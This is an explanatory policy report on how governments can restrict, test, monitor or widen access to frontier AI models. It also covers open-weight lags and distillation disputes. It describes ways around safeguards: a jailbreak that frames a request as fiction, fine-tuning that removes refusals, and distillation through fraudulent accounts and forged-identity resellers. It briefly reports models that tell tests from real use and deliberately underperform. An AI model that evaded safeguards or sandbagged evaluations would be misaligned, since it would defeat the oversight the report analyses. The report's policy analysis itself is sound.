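# Government policy on access to powerful AI models: restriction, testing, monitoring and wide release

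## How AI models reach users, and where governments can intervene

Government policy on access covers who may use a powerful AI model, in what form and under what conditions. These models are large computer programs that respond to instructions with text, images, software or actions on a computer. The same model can help a student revise, a firm keep its books and a fraudster write convincing letters, so any rule about the model affects all three.

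Much of the debate is about misuse, meaning deliberate use of a model to cause harm, as opposed to accidents or a model acting on its own. It centres on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Governments have to weigh the danger of misuse against the benefits of diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to more people, firms and countries.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A developer trains a model by using specialised chips to process vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. The finished weights are stored in a large file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer's help.

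A hosted model's file stays on the provider's computers. A user types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface (an API), and the provider's machines compute the answer and send it back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file for anyone to download. Other companies also download open weights and sell hosted access to them, so the same model can be available both ways.

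Developers and users can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure for refusing, blocking or reporting harmful use. Other safeguards run outside the weights, as software on the provider's computers that scans requests and answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as dialogue for a novel.

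A provider's options when something goes wrong depend on where the model file is. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, refuse it, close the account behind it, or switch the model off for everybody. None of this works on a published model that someone runs on their own computer, because the copy needs no connection to the developer. The provider's external filters do not come with it, and the user can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. A developer who regrets a release can delete the original file, but earlier downloads keep working and their owners can pass them on.

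### The gradient of release

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sorts them into six levels, using systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company whose platform distributes open models.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example, by original release |
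|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See selected results at most, or use a product built on the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions as the developer releases them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter prompts in an app or website | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, without some other components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
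| Fully open | Obtain everything, including training data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staged release doesn't fit neatly in this list because it describes a timetable, during which a model may pass through several of the other levels. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Stability AI began in a similar way with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version ahead of the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

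A developer can also limit hosted, API or downloadable access to selected people. This gating is easier to enforce on a hosted model, where the developer can revoke permission. Solaiman judged gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague, though it still creates some barrier.

The phrase "open source" blurs these levels. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger and colleagues, treats the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy and uses the phrase only for fully open models and models that anyone can download. If a law exempts "open-source models" without specifying which components the developer must publish, the exemption could cover a model released only as weights as well as one released with its data, code and documentation.

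Solaiman described a trade-off in which open release allows outside audits and research and keeps a few rich companies from holding all the power, but makes misuse harder to control. In the 2023 survey, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) tended to be open and more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed, but that pattern did not last.

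### What it takes to use a model

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares two models whose weights have been published, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It argues that release determines only whether a component of an AI system, such as its weights, is available. Whether people can use it also depends on resourcing (computers and money), technical usability (skill, interfaces and licence terms) and utility (whether the model does anything useful for a given person, for example in that person's language).

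Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes of memory at its original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte per weight. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip at the time, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. The paper's minimum for running the compressed version is eight chips, or $200,000. The full version with room for long documents needed twelve chips, or $300,000. Neither sum includes the servers. A customer could instead pay a hosting company $5 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $16 per million tokens of output to use the same model. Leaving input aside, $300,000 would have bought nearly 19 billion tokens of output.

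A model could be free to download, too expensive for most individuals to run on their own equipment, and cheap to use through somebody else's. Hardware costs are an unreliable protection against misuse because an attacker can rent chips by the hour. Developers can also train small models to imitate large ones by using the large models' outputs, a method called distillation. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

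An easy-to-use chat interface also lets people with no technical background do technical work, including people with malicious aims. Hosting a model does not give its provider complete control. Solaiman and colleagues note that thieves can steal the keys that identify paying API customers, and that fine-tuning through an API can override a closed model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. Their paper is a framework, though, and does not estimate how much any of these variables changes the amount of harm.

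### How many people use these models

The large user counts are all for hosted services. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a combined total of 1.2 billion weekly users on September 29, 2026. In early December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who pay. The February figure was 900 million. These counts are probably somewhat high. OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that multiple accounts and devices can produce duplicates, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

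Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Traffic through the APIs for Google's own models grew faster, from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures can't be added together because many people use both, and one count is weekly and the other monthly. No provider can count the people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

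Price already limits who can use the strongest AI models, before any government acts. An app may have a billion users, but not all of them can use a frontier model. On October 9 Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model, and consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released four days later.

Estimates of AI use by businesses differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. It reached 24.6% by the period ending October 4, according to a chart of the same survey in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Larger firms are more likely to use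 AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged six successive surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

Some estimates are higher than the Census figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from Ramp, which runs a business spending platform, showing that 55.9% of the US businesses in its transaction data paid for an AI product in September. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but a sample of one company's customers doesn't support that claim. The Census figure of about a quarter of US firms is a better guide to whom an access rule would affect. Many of those firms are too small to employ anyone who handles regulation. The share can be lower in other countries. A World Bank survey summarised in *THE DAILY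 SCRAPE* (Orrell, 2026) found that 23.4% of formal Indian firms used AI, compared with 42.7% of US firms on the same measure.

### From chip to target

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Solaiman's gradient and related schemes describe decisions that a developer makes about its own model. It proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead, sorting users by purpose into learning, exploration and frontier work. Governments can also intervene at other points. A useful example is the ability to find a security flaw in widely used software and write code that exploits it, which attackers want for breaking in and defenders want for finding the flaw first.

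Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. A government can require export licences for these chips or make data-centre companies check who rents them. It has to impose these controls long before anyone knows what a particular model will be able to do, and they can also affect weather forecasting and drug discovery, which use models trained on the same chips.

**Training.** A government can require developers to report very large training runs and to guard the weights against theft. It could also require them to leave hazardous material out of the training data. That would do little to limit a model's skill at finding software flaws, because this skill comes from ordinary programming ability.

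**Release.** Once the model exists, people can measure what it does. Pre-release testing assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its developer offers it widely. A government can require these tests, and can also forbid release until the results are satisfactory. If the developer plans to publish the weights, any decision to withhold them has to be made at this stage, because they can't be recalled afterwards.

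**Hosting.** A government can place continuing duties on the company that runs a hosted model, requiring it to filter requests, keep logs, report serious attempts at misuse, or suspend the service. It can place the same duties on companies that host other developers' open weights. It can also tell a distribution platform to take down a model file, which slows new downloads. Governments can act against a single provider too, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic.

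**User account.** Rules at this point determine who can use a model. They include identity checks, age limits, regional blocks and trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the general public. In October 2026, Google voluntarily limited its new Gemini 4 Carbon model at first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Identity checks require companies to collect personal data, and regional blocks shut out whole populations. People can get around either with a borrowed password.

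Governments can also intervene when someone uses a model, for example to write an exploit. A provider that hosts the model can refuse such requests or slow down an account that sends thousands of them, and a government can set minimum standards for these safeguards. However, a defender testing her own network may word her request exactly as an attacker would. Criminal law also applies at this stage, whichever model the offender used.

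**Target.** An attacker may exploit a flaw in the software of an organisation such as a hospital or water company. A government can require such organisations to install security updates promptly, keep backups and report break-ins. These measures build resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm even when attackers have capable AI. They help whether the attacker uses a hosted, downloaded or stolen model, or no AI. Most of the cost falls on organisations that had no part in building the model.

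If the attacker runs downloaded weights in private, controls on hosting and accounts no longer apply, nor does any monitoring of use. The government must then rely on any measures it took on chips, training and release, on criminal law, and on the target's defences. Much of the disagreement about open-weight models is over whether these are enough.

There are three broad positions on where governments should put their effort. One is to restrict the most capable models by keeping them on hosted services or reserving them for vetted users. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* takes this position. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and proposed staged or gated access, which Seger and colleagues thought would preserve many of the benefits of openness.

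Others would allow a model's release, even as open weights, only if assessors' tests showed that its dangerous capabilities were weak or its safeguards strong enough. This approach would cause some delay and depends heavily on the tests being accurate.

Supporters of wide access would let capabilities spread and focus on strengthening defences. They argue that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and governments, and keeps useful tools from defenders while determined attackers get them another way.

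## How quickly capabilities spread

Restricting a frontier model keeps its capabilities scarce only until someone outside the restriction has an equally good model. Training one gets cheaper over time, because better methods reduce the computing needed and the computing itself costs less. A rival can also copy some of the capabilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. And if another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, others can use it without training their own.

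### The falling cost of training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of getting more out of each dollar spent on computing. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

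Three AI developers with different budgets would reach a new capability at different times. The one with the largest budget would get there first. As the capability became cheaper to develop, the second could afford it, and eventually the third, but by then the first would have a much better model. A dangerous capability should therefore appear first at a few rich developers, who will have moved well beyond it by the time it becomes common.

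*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which cuts the cost of training a given capability by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.46 million after three. A company with $10 million to spend would have to wait about 15 months, and a group with $1 million about 31 months. Meanwhile, a leader that keeps spending $100 million would have a model after one year that would have cost $600 million at the start, and after three years one that would have cost $21.6 billion.

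The waits depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. It also cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, which would shorten the waits a little.

| Improvement per year | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Wait until it costs $1 million |
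|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate for algorithms) | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million | 2.6 years |
| 7.8× (6× for algorithms and 1.3× for cheaper computing) | $13 million | $1.6 million | $0.21 million | 2.2 years |

The rate is hard to measure. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, soon become too easy, so few cover both old and new models. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by fitting many overlapping benchmarks to a single scale. But estimating efficiency also requires knowing how much computing went into each model, and most developers of closed models don't publish that.

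Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It must therefore have got more out of each operation than outsiders supposed, which suggests that sixfold is too low, at least for Anthropic. Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms, though he thinks computing may be the most important resource for AI research.

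A faster rate at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean faster diffusion, because a rival benefits from a better method only after learning or rediscovering it. The calculation also leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and the difficulty of getting enough chips. It is probably best to read the table as showing the earliest date when a well-informed newcomer could afford the final training run.

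### The lag of open-weight models

Most people who want a capability don't need to train a model. In the example, four months of progress at the sixfold rate lowers the training cost only from $100 million to $55 million, and the group with $1 million has more than two years left to wait. If somebody publishes an equally good model after those four months, the group can download it that day and pay only to run it.

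Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed frontier between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

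"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference, so the test can count the two models as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

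The gap between open and closed models looks larger when measured in points. It averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. And closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

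An average over many subjects may also be a poor guide to a particular danger. On a separate index of cyber capabilities (skill at attacking and defending computer systems), the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and shows how much the estimated lag depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it 70 short cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack without help. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5,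 which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks, and a model might stall on them because it plans poorly, not only because it lacks hacking skill.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6. It found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, estimated the lag at 3.4 months using a commercial index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Estimates for GLM-5.2 therefore range from 3.4 to nearly seven months.

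It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI now estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capabilities has risen slightly.

These figures also measure past lags, between an open model and the older closed model it matches. A government considering a restriction wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens. On the index yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A lag of 3.4 months at 51 doesn't imply that open models will reach 60 with the same lag. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber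 capability in April 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat them.

*How far behind are open models?* raises a further problem, which may exaggerate the lag. The first model to cross a benchmark threshold has often had a lucky run. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky and appear to cross earlier than they should.

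### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, it released the weights on July 27. K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 in an early comparison. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Despite K3's strong general score, GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

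K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It is a "mixture of experts" model, whose network consists largely of separate blocks, called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. Tom's Hardware reports that 104.2 billion weights are active at a time. Each answer therefore takes much less computation than the total size suggests, but the whole model still has to be in memory.

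Moonshot stores the weights at about half a byte each, so they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (AI chips) for practical use, according to i-SCOOP. Sixty-four H100s would cost $1.6 million, excluding servers and electricity, at the $25,000 per chip that Solaiman and colleagues used in their 2025 comparison.

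Hosted access is much cheaper. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Fable and $5 for OpenAI's Sol. Moonshot's price drops to $0.30 for text its servers have recently processed, which may be most of the input in coding work.

Publication therefore made K3 available almost immediately to governments, hosting companies and anyone else who could buy or rent a rack of chips. People with ordinary computers have to use it through a hosting company, under that company's controls. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the pattern holds, by about the middle of 2027 people will be able to run a model with K3's abilities on a good home computer, without a hosting company's controls.

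### Distillation

K3 also set off a dispute between the US and Chinese governments over whether Moonshot had built it by distilling American models.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. The student's developer collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the teacher, usually through its API. The developer throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and fine-tunes the student on the rest until it gives similar answers to the same tasks. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades to train the student further.

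The teacher's answers are most useful for training a student model when they include its reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. A student trained only on final answers has to learn how to reach them without those steps as examples. Some providers therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to rivals secretly distilling its models on a large scale through fake accounts. In February 2026 it reported campaigns by three laboratories that together involved 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers).

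The largest campaign Anthropic has reported came later. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a letter dated June 10, seen by Reuters, that Anthropic sent to US senators and White House officials. In it, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5.

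The figure was much higher by the autumn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Most of the period the June letter covers falls within those months, so the two totals can't be added. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It attributes another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

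Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. China's Ministry of Commerce later answered the accusations about K3. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

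Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its count of exchanges is probably sound. Outsiders have less evidence about who was behind the accounts, and the company has a commercial interest in the question because the firms it accuses sell cheaper rivals to Claude. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of Qwen's ability came from them. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A real effect is therefore plausible, but a government can't tell from this how many months behind Qwen would be without the exchanges.

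More important for policy, those experiments also found that a student model can become better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit Claude's safeguards. A provider that blocks only hazardous answers may therefore still pass on much of the ability to produce them.

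Providers have several countermeasures, and Anthropic's report describes how some of them fared:

- **Closing accounts.** Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.
- **Hiding the reasoning.** One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests to find ways around this. Most of them failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.
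- **Stronger safeguards on the best models.** Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.
- **Withholding the model.** Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

A large resale market helps people get around identity checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so people there buy access through intermediaries, who forge identity documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks in person. Lawfare reports that the intermediaries' customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so they would still have customers if every AI company stopped distilling models.

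In mid-2026, the law offered little protection against large-scale distillation without permission. US export controls did not cover it, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Withholding a model seems to work best of these measures, but it also denies the model to honest customers and does nothing about models already on sale. The example of Z.ai suggests that if one company takes precautions, distillers will mostly switch to the next-best teacher model.

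### How widely people use Chinese open models

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and developers have adopted them widely. Fortune (2026), citing an August 14 Hugging Face report, reported 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. In that report, Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta had 227 million.

These numbers don't measure each model's share of use. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. A family with many small models will also get more downloads than a single very large model like K3, which few people have the hardware to run. Hugging Face's count excludes downloads from other sites and copies that people pass on directly.

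The figures do show that developers outside the big American companies have a ready alternative and are used to working with it. If a US rule made Claude or ChatGPT harder to get, many of them could switch without much trouble. The totals matter less for misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model.

### How long a restriction can delay access

If the US government limited a new capability to vetted users of American hosted models, and Chinese developers kept publishing weights as they did in 2026, anyone with enough hardware could probably run a similar model about four to seven months after the restricted one appeared. People with ordinary computers could use it through a hosting company at about the same time, and might be able to run a smaller equivalent themselves within a year or so.

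The delay before others match a capability could be longer if the capability were an unusually big jump, or if rivals had no chance to distil the model. Mythos is a test of both, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured the delay. The delay also grows by however long a developer keeps a model to itself before offering it to anyone.

If the weights were not published, most people would have to wait much longer. At the sixfold rate, an organisation with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 15 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 31 months behind. At the older threefold rate, the gaps would be about 25 and 50 months. The leader's main competitors could still catch up in a few months, since they can afford to train a comparable model without waiting for the cost to fall.

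The delay depends mostly on whether another well-funded developer, beyond the government's reach, decides to publish. Controls on chips may affect how soon such a developer has a model worth publishing. A single country's limits on its own hosted models don't directly affect that decision. Based on the 2026 record, its government should plan for a delay of months rather than years. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers have an open equivalent.

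## How to tell whether wider access adds to misuse

Delaying a capability by a few months is worthwhile only if people would have used it to do extra harm in that time. A count of AI-assisted crimes doesn't measure that extra harm. Some offenders who used a chatbot to commit fraud would have run the same fraud without AI, and others would have switched to a different model if theirs had been unavailable. The count also leaves out frauds that banks used AI to stop.

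A government needs to know the marginal risk, the harm a model's availability adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey that began with a summit of governments, found high-level consensus on judging the risks of open models this way. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

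### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. They had open-weight models in mind, but the same steps work for other changes in access. One of their examples is the use of AI to search software for flaws:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that might be. Here it could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state looking for flaws to exploit.
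2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks, and free attack kits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run similar tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that a closed model would be much safer, because its provider would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's.
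5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. The authors judged the marginal risk to be low, provided that defenders kept better access to the best tools and invested in using them, and that improving models didn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

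Models have become far better at finding flaws since then, so the 2024 assessment needs redoing. The framework can also lead to conclusions against openness. The paper applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, and concluded that open models added considerable risk.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. These gaps don't make the studies wrong, but they help explain why researchers talk past each other. One researcher shows that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, and another replies that the information is already online. Both can be right, because they are addressing different steps of the framework.

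Whether wider access adds to misuse also depends on what it is compared with. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, counts a risk of open weights as marginal, meaning additional, only if it is greater than the risk from closed models and from other technology such as search engines. For policies that restrict publication, the risk must also be greater than the risk from weights already published.

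That last condition is sensible, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is already online. But it allows the baseline to rise with every release. If each of ten successive models raises expected harm by 5% over the one before, each looks nearly harmless, but together they raise it by 63%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns about this compounding. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

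Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What a model can do, even before release | Whether a person would succeed with it |
| Controlled uplift trials | How much a model improves people's performance on a set task | How many people would try |
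| Incident statistics | That some harm has occurred, and of what kind | How much would have occurred anyway |
| Providers' threat reports | How offenders use a hosted model | What people do with downloaded weights |

Capability tests are the quickest of these methods. Testers give a model dangerous or closely related tasks and score the results. To estimate marginal risk, they run the same tests on models that people can already get. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss weights that year. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks, as an attacker might, and compared it with other models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. They did not fine-tune those open models in the same way, so the comparison may exaggerate the risk that gpt-oss added.

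A high score on a multiple-choice test can also overstate the danger if the real task takes months in a laboratory. A low score may be falsely reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments.

In uplift trials, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do a task with or without an AI model, then compare the groups. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might be more skilled than those who didn't.

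Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that volunteers can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but half the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's rate rises to 30%, and measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

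The smaller difference also takes a much larger trial to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. At that threshold, a trial needs about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference, and about 600 in each group for the 10-point one. For comparison, a large trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had 527 teams, or an average of 44 for each combination of weapon type and experimental group.

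*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that trials should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for this kind of precision, because regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. Such descriptions can show which step of a task AI makes easier, and therefore where to put a defence, but they are less useful to a government that has to approve or block a release.

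The choice of comparison group can mislead too. A trial that compares people using a new model with people using a search engine measures the uplift from having AI at all. To find out what the new model adds, researchers need another group that uses the best model already available.

Incident statistics come from the real world, but most public databases rely on news stories or voluntary reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how often people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use does. If use doubles and the share of incidents that reach the press rises by half, the count triples even if the harm per use stays the same.

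Researchers searched one database for records of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 records summarised many cases, and the researchers estimated that the 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. They recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no answer when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

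Databases contain even less information about whether safeguards worked, and cases where they did are rarely reported at all. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures and attacks involving AI agents, the sources for 390 of 487 records don't cover how the controls performed.

Providers know more about individual offenders because they can read the requests and follow an account over time. Their threat reports can show, for example, that a fraudster used a model to translate messages but wrote the scheme himself. The totals in these reports are less informative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in an index of AI incidents, notes that the totals include harm that each company prevented and depend on how much it invests in detection. A provider that hires more investigators will probably report more misuse.

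None of this covers downloaded weights that people run privately. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models as an indirect signal, but it is a weak one because the people most likely to download a model for misuse are those who expect a provider to ban them. When a provider tightens its safeguards and finds less misuse, the offenders may have given up or moved to open weights.

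### An invented calculation

The following numbers are invented. Criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on a country's businesses without AI, and 3,000 with open access to a new model. In both cases 2% succeed, and each success costs $100,000.

AI appears to have added 2,000 attacks and $4 million in losses. But suppose each added attacker makes one attack, and 80% of them would switch to another model if the government restricted the one they use. The restriction would then prevent only 400 attacks, or $0.8 million in losses.

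Defenders may use the model too. If they could cut the success rate of attacks to 1.5% with open access but not under restriction, open access would lead to less harm.

| Scenario | Attacks | Success rate | Yearly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2% | $2.0 million |
| Open access, same defences | 3,000 | 2% | $6.0 million |
| Restriction, same defences | 2,600 | 2% | $5.2 million |
| Open access, better defences | 3,000 | 1.5% | $4.5 million |
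| Restriction, but defenders keep access | 2,600 | 1.5% | $3.9 million |

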